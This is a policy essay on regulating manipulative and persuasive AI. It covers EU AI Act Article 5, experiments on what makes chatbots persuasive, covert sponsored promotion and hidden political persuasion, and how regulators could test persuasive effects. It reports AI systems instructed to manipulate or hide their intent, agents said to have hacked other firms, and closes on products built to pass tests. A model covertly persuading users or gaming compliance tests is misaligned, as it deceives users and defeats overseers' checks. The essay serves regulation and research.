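The chances of proving each element probably aren't independent in practice. A chat log in which an AI companion talks a user out of seeing a doctor is evidence of the technique, the decision and the risk of harm. Proof is hardest when each element needs separate evidence, as when a technique is visible in single messages but the harm builds up over months.

The European Commission limits the ban further by saying that authorities should interpret it narrowly, because breaches carry the act's highest fines. This is a reasonable protection for companies, but a smaller fine might have made a broader ban easier to justify.

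### Too narrow, too broad or too vague

Most of the criticism of Article 5 concerns the 2021 proposal, and the final text addresses some of it. In *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence*, Cohen (2023) argued that the proposal focused on hidden stimuli, when the real danger was AI's ability to find and exploit a particular person's weaknesses. She noted that the evidence for subliminal persuasion is mixed and that what people can perceive varies with age, tiredness and hunger, so a message might be subliminal for one viewer and obvious to another. The final text also covers manipulative and deceptive techniques, which largely meets this objection. But Article 5(1)(b) still treats vulnerability as a trait of certain groups, which she also criticised.

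Cohen's objection to the causation requirement has held up better. She thought linking an AI system to a particular harm would be a "significant hurdle", partly because nobody can fully explain how a deep learning system reaches its outputs. The lack of an explanation may matter less, since a randomised experiment can show that a system changes behaviour without anyone knowing how it works. But experiments are much less useful for rare and serious harms, which Article 5 is mainly about.

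She also objected that the proposal ignored harm to society. If an AI misled 100,000 voters about a party's tax plan, it might damage an election without injuring any of them. The final text covers groups, and the Commission says individual harms may combine with "broader societal harms". But the article still requires significant harm to a person or group, and it isn't clear that casting a misinformed vote would qualify. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that political targeting based on profiling could have a significant effect on citizens without doing significant harm. Article 5 is therefore probably a weak protection against political persuasion, the subject of most experiments on AI persuasion.

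Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius worried about harm that accumulates without any single event being serious. In its guidelines, the Commission now tells authorities to consider cumulative effects. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius would have preferred to look beyond harm tests, and pointed to Canada's privacy law, which allows companies to use personal information only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. A similar test for AI would be a mechanism ban in the form of a standard. The shopping assistant's €4 would then be irrelevant, because the test would be whether hiding the commission is acceptable.

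Criticism has continued since the act became law. In *The AI Act Manipulation Gap*, an article in the Emory International Law Review, Boine (2025) calls the final provisions "critically under-inclusive" because they focus on subliminal techniques and purposeful manipulation. Boine would read the act's terms more broadly and define manipulation as "using someone as a means against themselves". This definition does not mention harm, so on its own it would probably cover an AI companion that uses a person's loneliness to keep them online. The Commission already reads "purposefully" broadly, so that no human has to intend anything, but a court could still take the word more literally.

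Grady, in *EU's AI Act Resurrects Subliminal Messaging Panic*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, argued that the proposed ban went too far and responded to an unfounded fear. The popcorn experiment that made subliminal advertising famous in 1957 was a hoax, and Grady cited a 2004 meta-analysis that found no statistically significant effect. He worried that the ban would keep useful products out of Europe, such as a smartwatch that encourages longer exercise or a wearable that reduces hunger with vibrations too faint to feel. He would have allowed undisclosed subliminal techniques but treated them as high-risk, with assessments before release and monitoring afterwards.

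The harm condition protects most of Grady's examples. According to Arthur Cox, the Commission says the ban does not cover a system that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The hunger device is a less certain case, because it might help most of its users and seriously harm one with an eating disorder. Its maker can't tell from the article how many such users would make significant harm "reasonably likely".

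In *Regulating AI*, Zhong, O'Neill and Hoffmann (2024) criticise this uncertainty. They argue that Article 5 uses ambiguous terms and doesn't specify which manipulation techniques AI might use. They offer their own definitions and draw on psychology and behavioural economics to identify three subliminal and five manipulative techniques. The Commission reduced the problem a year later by supplying definitions and examples, but it kept the case-by-case assessment of harm.

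The ban could fail to stop some harmful products while deterring harmless ones. An authority may be unable to prove a breach by a companion app that harms people. Meanwhile, a company with a turnover of €2 billion, facing a possible fine of €140 million, might abandon a harmless product because its lawyers can't rule out a breach. More precise terms would reduce both problems. Removing the harm condition would make enforcement easier but increase the risk to harmless products.

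### Guidance, enforcement and two new bans

The guidelines are not binding. Authoritative interpretation is left to the EU's Court of Justice (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025). Under the guidelines, authorities designated by each member state enforce Article 5, and anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to them. Companies have been liable to penalties since August 2025, but there seems to have been no public decision under Article 5(1)(a) yet. The answers to the two cases above therefore rest on the Commission's reading, which no court has tested.

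The Commission's own enforcement has concentrated on dangers other than persuasion. On 2 August 2026 it gained powers to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It lists "harmful manipulation" among the systemic risks it will watch for (McNeil, 2026, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*). But in the first test of the rules (Euronews, 2026, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*), the Commission's AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents hacked other firms, and lawyers disagree about whether the act covers such incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

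The EU has also amended Article 5, though not its provisions on manipulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Both bans took effect on 2 December 2026. The new wording, quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), has no significant-harm condition, so an authority that finds an app producing such images doesn't have to show that anyone suffered psychological damage.

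The new bans limit over-inclusion in a different way. A developer breaches them if it intends its system to produce the material, or if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the developer lacks reasonable safeguards. A business that merely uses the system breaches them only if it does so for that purpose. A legislature could write a ban on manipulation in the same form. It might prohibit companion chatbots from urging users to cut off their friends, if testers can reproduce the behaviour and the developer has no adequate safeguards. The authority would need to run the chatbot many times and examine the developer's precautions, but it wouldn't have to trace anyone's self-harm to a conversation. This would work only for techniques that a legislature can describe and that nearly everyone agrees are wrong, conditions that sexual images meet more easily than flattery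 or guilt.

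## Whether the technique used predicts the effect

A legislature may be able to precisely define a technique that everyone agrees is wrong but that does little to change people's minds. Banning a technique will reduce an AI system's effect if the technique produces that effect. Otherwise, a firm can drop the technique, comply fully and persuade people as much as before. El-Sayed and colleagues hope for a "double impact", in which preventing manipulation also prevents bad outcomes, but this depends on the manipulative techniques producing those outcomes.

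The effect of banning a technique depends on how much better that technique works than the best lawful replacement. Suppose a chatbot that appeals to guilt shifts opinion by 10 points. If the best replacement shifts it by only 4, a ban reduces the effect by 6 points. If the operator can switch to statistics and get 9, the ban reduces it by only 1. The replacement can even work better than the banned technique, as the teaser did compared with the plea in the companions' goodbyes.

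### Telling a model to manipulate

Akbulut and colleagues tested the link most directly, in experiments with Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 people across three domains. In public policy, the model argued for or against a proposal. In finance, people divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and the model argued for one of them. In health, people chose between two invented food supplements.

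The researchers randomly divided participants into three roughly equal groups. One group talked to the model instructed to use manipulative cues, another talked to the model given only a hidden goal, and the third read the cards. The researchers then checked whether people had changed sides or become firmer in their existing view, and whether they would take a practical step, such as signing a petition, or give up part of their bonus.

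A language model then searched the policy conversations for eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, attacks on an out-group, attempts to make people doubt their surroundings, and attempts to make them doubt their own perception. The table compares how often the cues appeared with what people did. The outcome percentages come from the published counts and odds ratios.

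| Public policy studies | Told to use cues | Hidden goal only | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with at least one cue | 30.3% | 8.8% | n/a |
| Changed sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Hardened an existing view | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Agreed to sign a petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Agreed to donate | 15% | 15% | 12% |

None of the four differences between the two AI groups was statistically significant. The model with only a hidden goal used cues in 71% fewer replies than the model with manipulative instructions, but it was only slightly less influential. Compared with the cards, its effect on changing sides was about 14 points, versus 18 for the model with manipulative instructions.

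The cues may still have had an effect. The counts of people who changed sides give a 95% confidence interval of roughly −3 to +9 points for the difference between the two models. At the top of that range, the manipulative instructions would account for about half of the effect.

Across all three domains, three of the twelve comparisons between the two AI groups showed a significant difference. All three were in finance and health, and in each the manipulative instructions had the larger effect. In finance, 49% of people hardened their existing preference after talking to the model with those instructions, against 42% with the other model. In health, 59% hardened their preference, against 50%, and 55% changed their preferred supplement, against 41%.

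The 14-point gap in health is the best evidence here that a ban on manipulation would reduce an effect, but the manipulative instructions may have worked partly by making the model more engaging. Without them, the model did no better than the cards in health, and did worse at hardening people's views. Participants also found it less knowledgeable than the model with the instructions (2.8 against 3.3 out of 5) and less helpful (2.7 against 3.2). Akbulut and colleagues suspect that built-in safeguards on health topics made it less engaging there. The researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, so it isn't clear whether the manipulative model used more of them in health.

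Akbulut and colleagues also found that people were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when the model attacked an out-group or cast doubt on the people and institutions around them. If these associations are causal, banning guilt appeals would make a political chatbot slightly more persuasive.

The correlations don't adequately support that conclusion. A model may use guilt when someone is already resisting, which would make guilt look ineffective even if it helped. The researchers didn't correct for the number of correlations they tested, so some may be due to chance. The language model that counted the cues was about 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% on a set made up largely of difficult ones, and counting errors tend to make real links look weaker. In the companion experiment, where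 the researchers assigned the goodbye message at random, the guilt-inducing plea did keep people online a little longer. Guilt may work better at delaying a goodbye than at changing someone's view on farm subsidies.

Flattery, which New York prohibits for minors, may also matter less than legislators expect. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations with an AI, reports null findings that are evidence against sycophancy being a main tool of persuasion. But the AI validated what people said in at least 94% of conversations in every condition, so the study provides little evidence about an AI that never does so.

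### Facts, length and speed

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on what explains an AI's political influence, with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model for nine minutes on average, and rated it again. The researchers randomly gave the model one of eight prompts.

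A basic prompt, which only told the model to be as persuasive as it could, moved people 8.34 points further than a control group. A prompt to supply facts and evidence moved them 10.60 points, or 27% more. Prompts based on two well-known methods from political psychology did worse than the basic one: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories.

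Each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with a further 0.30 points of opinion change, and differences in the number of claims explained 44% of the variation between experimental conditions. Making factual claims therefore seems to predict the effect, but it is the technique a legislature would least want to ban.

The effect of prompting for information also depends on the model. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave the same information prompt to newer models in two experiments with 19,145 Americans and found no overall benefit. In the second experiment, the prompt raised the effect of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points, measured as the change in the share of people on the model's side, but cut the effect of GPT-5 from 20.4 to 11.0. With the plain prompt, GPT-5 often urged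 people to do something, such as calling their representative, and this strategy had the strongest association with attitude change. Citing sources and numbers had no association with it. The prompts were randomly assigned, but the strategy results are correlations. A ban on one technique could therefore weaken one company's model and strengthen another's, and its effect could change with the next release.

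Whether the technique predicts the effect also depends on what the law is trying to prevent. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask British adults to sign real petitions. Their second experiment compared eight strategies. Some relied on emotion, anticipated regret or a series of growing commitments, and one relied on information about the issue. All eight raised the share of people who signed, by 16.2 to 23.7 percentage points. The information strategy was among the best at changing attitudes but the worst at getting signatures.

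These results allow a rough estimate of what a ban could achieve. The best single strategy, helping people plan how they would act, added 21.2 points. If a law prohibited it, an operator could switch to asking for gradually larger commitments and still get 20.6. If a law prohibited everything except information about the issue, the effect would fall by about a third, from 23.7 points for all the strategies combined to 16.2. Across conditions, the effects on attitudes and on signing were uncorrelated, so a ban chosen because it reduces opinion change might have no effect on behaviour.

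One restriction on means, limiting the length and speed of replies, clearly did reduce persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with elite competitive debaters. The models averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers made the AI write about 51 words and wait about 92 seconds, its effect fell by 4.2 points, from roughly 14 to 10, and it only tied with debaters who had received coaching.

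That is a fall of about 30%, and the random assignment makes it good evidence that the restriction caused the fall. A legislature could copy the restriction, since words and seconds are easy to count. But the law would then restrict length and speed rather than manipulation, and would shorten honest answers as much as misleading ones. The researchers changed length and speed together, so the experiment doesn't show whether limiting only one would be enough.

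### What a ban on personalisation would remove

Many people worry that AI will use personal data to find each person's weaknesses, and New York's act already restricts what a chatbot may remember about a minor. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of personalising a model's arguments. They put a person's initial opinion and reasons into the prompt, trained models on conversations that included personal details such as age, gender and party, and used those details to choose between replies.

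Together, these personalisation methods added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval, 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point in any study. If a model that argues with facts shifts opinion by 10.60 points and personalisation raises this to 11.03, banning personalisation would reduce the shift by about 4%. Even at the top of the confidence interval, the reduction would be less than 6%. Replacing the information prompt with the basic one would reduce the shift by 21%.

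Other researchers have found larger effects. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes 2024 work by Matz and colleagues in which messages that ChatGPT had matched to people's psychological profiles were significantly more influential than unmatched ones, and also affected how much people would pay or donate. The results may differ because a personality profile is more useful to a persuader than someone's age and party, or because Matz and colleagues tested messages rather than conversations. In a conversation, a model can respond to what the person has just said, so stored data adds less. A ban on personalisation would not remove that ability unless it also stopped the model from reading the user's replies.

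Personalisation could matter more in a long relationship with an AI. In *Tailored to you*, 992 people discussed relationship advice with a model on five consecutive days. Some talked to a model that remembered earlier sessions, some to one that had a profile drawn from a survey, and the rest to one that had neither. How close people felt to the AI, and how competent and useful they found it, changed mainly because they kept using it, not because it knew about them. Personalisation did affect how they sought advice and shared information. A ban on memory might therefore change what users disclose but do little to stop them becoming attached. However, the study lasted only five days, while people use companion apps for months, and it didn't test whether the model could change anyone's political views.

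The evidence supports the 4% figure for a single political conversation. The figure could differ in other settings, such as shopping, where personalisation might matter more.

### Sponsored books

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment from January and February 2026 in which 2,012 American eBook readers were asked to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. A fifth of the books each person saw were "sponsored". These were chosen at random, so they were no better or worse than the rest, and people choosing blindly would have taken one about 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to a chatbot based on one of five leading models.

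The table's last column measures how well people identified the promoted books, as the share of the books they named that were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Identified the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
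| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Disclosure through a warning and labels lowered the share of people choosing a sponsored book by only 5.7 percentage points, a difference that chance could explain. The warning that halved political persuasion in Orchinik and Rand's experiment may have worked better because it explained how an AI can mislead, whereas a label only marks a product. Timing may also matter, since *Whale You Go Green?* (2026) cites earlier research in which people complied less after a just-in-time warning. A law that only requires disclosure could therefore have a large effect or almost none, depending on what the operator shows and when.

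A ban on covert persuasion would prohibit the chatbot that hid its intent, which got 40.7% of people to choose a sponsored book, but allow the labelled one, which got 55.5% to do so. A company that switched to the labelled chatbot would comply with the ban and sell more sponsored books. Concealment reduced the effect because the models promoted the sponsored books less strongly. For example, they personalised their pitches less and described the other books more fully.

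The ban would still benefit people's autonomy, because they were much better at identifying promotion when the chatbot disclosed it. But it wouldn't reduce the effect, so it wouldn't help a legislature that wanted fewer people to buy sponsored products.

Salvi and colleagues found that the sales technique that best predicted success was adding caveats and warnings about the books that weren't sponsored, followed by describing those books flatly. Personalisation came third, and was associated with an increase of 11.8 points in the chance that someone chose a sponsored book. This figure isn't comparable with the 0.43 points in the political experiments, because it measures a change in the share of people making a choice rather than movement on an opinion scale. When to personalise was also left to the models, which may have done so mostly with people who had told them a lot and were already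 interested.

Outright false claims were rare, and most of the successful techniques would be hard to prohibit. A caveat about a rival book may be true, and no law can require equal enthusiasm about every product. A ban on the instruction to persuade looks more promising. Removing that instruction lowered the chatbot's rate to 26.8%, eliminating 34.4 of the 38.8 percentage points (89%) by which the persuasive chatbot beat the search page. Salvi and colleagues suggest separating a system's recommendations from its commercial objectives. That would also be a mechanism ban, but it would apply to the goal a company gives its model rather than to the model's wording.

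### Hidden persuasion over eight weeks

The most recent experiment on covert political persuasion used newer models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for all eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

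The eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. Expressed as votes on a proposal for $1,500 a month, the shifts are about 1 and 21 percentage points. The 1-point estimate could be due to chance, although the 0.034 shift on the full attitude scale was statistically significant.

Hidden persuasion failed partly because the chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. It mentioned the topic in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention, even after the researchers added features that steered users towards economic topics. But the people it reached also changed their views much less than those who had the open conversation, probably because a passing remark is a weak argument. Users also sensed that something was wrong. They rated the chatbot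 as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

A ban on covert political persuasion would thus target the weaker method. It might still be worth having, because a hidden instruction can apply to every user, while an open conversation requires a willing one. If the estimates are right, open conversations with only about 5% of users would change as many votes as a hidden instruction applied to everyone. It is unclear whether a company could get even 5% of its users to listen to a political argument.

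Covertness does seem to help when a design works by escaping attention. Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2026), in *SusBench*, inserted manipulative designs into real shopping and travel websites and watched 29 people use them. Participants avoided guilt-inducing wording and fake reviews more than 85% of the time, but avoided preselected options, confusing wording and hidden information less than half the time. The sample is tiny, but the pattern makes sense because a pre-ticked box, unlike an argument, works best when nobody notices it. On a checkout page, banning preselected options would probably reduce unwanted purchases more than banning appeals to guilt.

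### Aiming nearer the cause

Supporters of mechanism bans can reply that manipulation is a process harm and deserves a ban whether or not it works. On that view, the policy studies by Akbulut and colleagues are encouraging, because changing the instructions removed most of the manipulative cues. The reply is consistent, but it changes the ban's purpose. A legislature that relies on it should judge the law by how often chatbots manipulate people, and shouldn't promise that the law will protect elections or savings.

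Supporters could also move the ban to training. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds. The chatbot drafted at least twelve replies at each turn, and the second model picked the most promising. This added 2.32 points to the effect of open-source models. It raised the effect of a small model that can run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with that of a much larger version of GPT-4o from August 2024. For models that leading companies had already trained extensively, it added only 0.63 points.

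A ban on training for persuasion would therefore matter most for small open models, but it would be hard to enforce there because anyone can download and modify them in private. It would also miss persuasion that arises from ordinary training. Two versions of GPT-4o of similar size but with different later training differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness, and outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI meant to make the newer one more persuasive. If it didn't, a ban based on the developer's purpose wouldn't apply, but an outcome limit could.

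The remaining candidate for a ban is inaccuracy. The methods that made models more persuasive in these experiments also tended to make them less accurate. With the information prompt, 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims, not the cause of the added persuasion. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but its persuasive effect didn't increase.

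The effect of an accuracy rule on persuasion would depend on how developers comply. The most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training made about 22 claims per conversation, of which 30% were inaccurate, and moved opinion by an estimated 15.9 points. If a developer deleted the six or seven inaccurate claims without replacing them, the effect might fall by about 2 points, assuming each claim adds 0.30 points. If it replaced them with accurate ones, the effect would hardly change. Most developers would probably replace them, because current models can search for a real statistic in seconds. People would still come away with fewer false beliefs, so the rule would reduce one kind of harmful outcome even if opinion shifted as much as before.

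## Whether persuasive effects can be measured well enough to enforce a limit

A legislature can set an outcome limit without knowing which techniques work, but someone then has to measure the effect accurately enough to convince a court. Researchers already measure AI persuasion routinely. A compliance test is harder because the result has to fall clearly above or below the limit, and the developer has a lot to lose.

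### How a compliance test would run

Suppose a law caps the persuasive effect of a conversation at 5 points on a 0–100 scale. To test a model, the regulator fixes the model version, its instructions, the topics and what the control group does before recruiting participants. Participants rate their agreement with a statement. A computer then randomly assigns each person to talk to the model or join the control group, and afterwards they rate the statement again. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings. Because the assignment is random, only the conversation or chance can explain a difference.

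The confidence interval allows for random error. If the developer has to prove compliance, the model passes when the top of a one-sided 95% interval is below 5. A model whose true effect is exactly 5 then has a 5% chance of passing.

The number of participants depends on how close the model is to the cap and how much people's ratings vary. Take a model with a true effect of 4, and assume that final ratings have a standard deviation (a measure of their spread) of 25 points. To give this compliant model an 80% chance of passing, each group needs

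*n* = 2 × (1.645 + 0.842)² × 25² ÷ (5 − 4)² ≈ 7,700 people.

The 1.645 comes from the 95% confidence level and the 0.842 from the 80% chance of passing.

Much of the variation in people's ratings exists before they talk to the model, so the regulator can adjust for their first ratings, as Hackenburg and colleagues did in their 2025 experiments. If first ratings explain 64% of the variance in final ratings, each group needs 36% as many people, or about 2,800.

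The assumed standard deviation of 25 points may be too low. In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, the open conversation's effect of 0.36 standard deviations equaled 0.49 points on a five-point scale, which implies a standard deviation of about 34 on a 0–100 scale. But their standard errors suggest that earlier answers explained roughly three quarters of the variance, probably because the researchers had asked about the topic several times. The two corrections partly cancel out.

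| True effect (cap of 5) | Standard deviation | Variance explained by earlier answers | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 | None | 7,700 |
| 4 | 25 | 64% | 2,800 |
| 4 | 34 | 64% | 5,100 |
| 4 | 34 | 75% | 3,600 |
| 3 | 25 | 64% | 700 |
| 4.5 | 25 | 64% | 11,100 |

A developer can therefore save a lot of money by staying well below the cap. With 2,800 people per group, a model passes if its measured effect is below about 4.3. If the regulator had to prove a breach instead, it would need a measured effect above about 5.7, and it would miss a model with a true effect of 5.5 about two thirds of the time.

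A single test of this size is feasible. Hackenburg and colleagues collected data from 76,977 people in just over five months. But the number of participants grows quickly if the law requires separate tests for different subjects and places. Separate tests for each of the three domains and three countries that Akbulut and colleagues covered would require nine tests and about 50,000 people for each version of a model.

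With nine tests, a compliant model is also more likely to fail at least one. If it has an 80% chance of passing each test and the results are independent, it has only a 13% chance of passing all nine. Raising its chance of passing all nine to 80% takes about 5,900 people per group, or 106,000 per version. At an invented price of $5 per person, a developer that released four versions a year would pay about $2.1 million. A regulator that tested ten models at once could cut the cost by nearly half by using one control group for all of them.

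Skipping the test for minor updates would be risky. Hackenburg and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-4o and found effects of 8.62 and 11.76 points. A ten-point cap would have allowed one and prohibited the other, although both had the same product name.

### The comparison, the setting and the question

Experiments show that the measured effect depends heavily on the control group. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o was 2.94 points, or 41%, more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. The message therefore moved people by about 7 points and the conversation by about 10. GPT-4o would exceed a five-point cap if the control group saw nothing persuasive, but not if the control group read the message. In later experiments, they had the control group chat with an AI about a non-political topic, so both groups at least spent time with a chatbot.

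Whoever writes the control material also influences the result. The control cards that Akbulut and colleagues used were unusually persuasive in the health studies, where they changed the minds of 46% of readers, compared with 31% in public policy. The researchers suggest that people may have trusted the health cards more because they looked like reviews from focus groups. A developer allowed to write its own cards could make its model seem less persuasive by writing more persuasive cards, so the regulator should write them.

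Results from one domain are a poor guide to another. When given manipulative instructions, the model strengthened people's preferences more than the cards did, by 32 percentage points in finance but by only about 1 in health. A law that required testing only for health advice would have missed the larger effect in finance.

The evidence on whether effects differ between countries is less clear. Akbulut and colleagues found significant differences between India and the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons, but these comparisons combined people who talked to the AI with people who read the cards. Indian participants may have responded differently to any information, not just to the AI. To find out whether a British test is valid for India, a regulator would need to compare the AI's advantage over the cards in each country.

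The test also has to measure the right outcome, since effects on attitudes didn't predict effects on petition signing in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. The conversations changed attitudes mostly among people who didn't already support the cause, but got signatures mostly from existing supporters. A chatbot that is good at mobilising supporters could therefore pass a test of opinion change.

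A cap on behaviour would require a bigger trial, because people either sign or don't, and their earlier opinions probably predict signing less well. If about a quarter of participants sign, the same test with a five-point cap and a true effect of 4 points needs around 23,000 people per group.

Asking for consent could also affect the measurement. Velez and colleagues told participants that they might encounter persuasive information, as research ethics usually requires. Orchinik and Rand cut political persuasion by about half with a short warning, so a detailed consent form could make a model look safer than it is for users who never see one. Akbulut and colleagues instead told people in the finance and health studies that they were testing a new platform, and explained the deception afterwards. A regulator would have to decide whether to mislead thousands of citizens to get a realistic result.

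People who drop out cause a smaller problem. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants left after being assigned to a group, and the rate differed somewhat between groups. If people whom the AI annoys are more likely to leave, the results will overstate how persuadable people are. The researchers checked this by assuming that everyone who left had kept their original opinion, and their main results held.

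### Time, minorities and serious harm

A limit must specify when the effect is measured as well as how large it can be, because persuasion fades. A month after a conversation with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the persuasive effect remained. An effect of 10 points would have fallen to about 4, so the model would breach a five-point cap on the day of the conversation but comply a month later. The later measurement seems closer to what a legislature usually cares about, except in the week before an election.

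Small effects that build up are harder to detect. If a chatbot moved its users by a tenth of a point every week and the changes added up, it would reach a five-point cap in about a year. A one-week test would need roughly 278,000 people per group to detect the weekly change reliably. A year-long test would need far fewer people, but the developer would probably replace the model before the results came in.

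Velez and colleagues found no clear sign of such a build-up. Their weekly estimates of the effect of hidden persuasion ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 standard deviations over the treatment period, with no statistically significant effect in any week. This is reassuring for one subject over eight weeks, but it is weak evidence about an AI companion that someone talks to every night for two years. The experiment was also hard to organise. The researchers emailed 4.97 million voters to find 3,160 who used the chatbot enough to take part.

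A legislature also has to decide whether the cap applies to each persuasive conversation or to the average user. In their results, the open conversation moved people by about 12 points on a 0–100 scale, while eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved the average user by about 1. A five-point cap would prohibit the open conversation and allow the hidden campaign, which most people would find more objectionable.

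An average can also hide a badly affected minority. If a model moves 5% of people by 60 points and everyone else by 1, its average effect is just under 4 and it complies. Effects often differ between groups in real data. In the 2025 experiments, persuasive conversations moved people by 9.4 points on average, but moved those who initially disagreed by 15.2. A regulator could apply the cap to each group separately, but testing a group that makes up 5% of the population means recruiting twenty times as many people or knowing in advance how to find its members, and nobody has a reliable way to identify everyone who is especially easy to manipulate.

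Experiments mostly cannot measure serious harm. If one person in 10,000 harmed themselves each year without a product and two in 10,000 did with it, a trial would need about 185,000 people per group for a year to detect the difference. Akbulut and colleagues call inducing real harm in an experiment indefensible, so they used low stakes, such as a bonus of a few dollars. Nobody knows how well a person's willingness to risk a $1 bonus predicts whether the same chatbot could persuade them to give up their savings.

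A cap on opinion change is therefore enforceable at a reasonable cost, at least for a single conversation on a chosen subject. Enforcing a cap on injuries would require comparing users with non-users, which gives much less certain results.

### Simulated users and live monitoring

Trials would be much cheaper if language models could replace human participants. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 391 people in the United Kingdom. The participants gave their opinions on universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs, read three Reddit comments on each subject, and gave their opinions again. The researchers then had six language models predict each person's final opinion from their personality, demographic details and starting opinion.

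Five of the six models showed no significant lean overall. Their predictions for individuals were worse, and were off by an average of 0.64 to 0.82 steps on a five-step scale. Simulated people changed their minds more often than real people but by smaller amounts, and the models couldn't predict which comments people would find convincing. When the models also had to generate the starting opinions, all six failed. Current models may do better, although the newer and more capable models in this comparison weren't consistently more accurate.

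A regulator could perhaps use such simulations to estimate an average effect if it first surveyed real people about their opinions. But it couldn't use them to find the few people who change their minds dramatically, because simulated people rarely do.

Developers could also choose a simulation that gives them a favorable result. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) compared two simulated targets facing the same deliberately naive persuader. An ordinary language model moved by 0.076 towards the persuader's position, while a target built from a network of linked beliefs moved by 0.069 in the opposite direction. The choice of target also changed how leading models ranked as persuaders.

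Some published scores for "opinion shift" involve no people. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes a test in which ten models tried to change the stance of another language model. The average shift ranged from 2.69 for GPT-5.2 to 5.21 for Gemini 3 Pro. The scale differs from the one used in human trials, so these scores shouldn't be compared with a five-point legal cap.

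The models' ranking also changes with the task. ByteDance's Doubao model had the lowest success rate of the ten at reversing an attitude (82.2%) and the highest at manipulating a vote (94.4%). The scores also depend heavily on the target. When Liu and colleagues trained two target models to resist persuasion, the average shift fell by about 60% for one and 49% for the other, although the persuaders hadn't changed. Simulations like these could help a regulator decide which models to test on people first, but they are poor evidence that a model has breached a limit.

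Monitoring real use is a more promising substitute. An operator could keep a random 1% of its users on a version with neutral instructions and survey both groups every month. This would measure the effect on people who use the product in their own way, including any build-up over time. Operators already run similar experiments to increase sales. Getting enough users to respond would be difficult. Velez and colleagues got 81% of participants to complete the final survey, but they paid $10 for it, and a survey of unpaid users would probably reach a small, unrepresentative group. Users would also have to agree to take part. If the operator had developed its own persuasive model, neutral instructions might not remove the effect.

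Conversation logs can show how often a model has a chance to persuade. An Anthropic analysis that Velez and colleagues cite found that elections or voting came up in about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026. If 3% of users had a conversation that moved them by 10 points, the average shift across all users would be 0.3 points. A regulator could combine a trial of the model with such a count to estimate the model's total influence without surveying millions of people.

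### Products built to pass the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the standard example of a product that complied only during the test. American law capped the pollution from a car's exhaust and let manufacturers decide how to stay below the cap. As Coglianese explains in *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (The Regulatory Review), the onboard computers apparently detected when the cars were connected to laboratory equipment. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times as much pollution as people had assumed.

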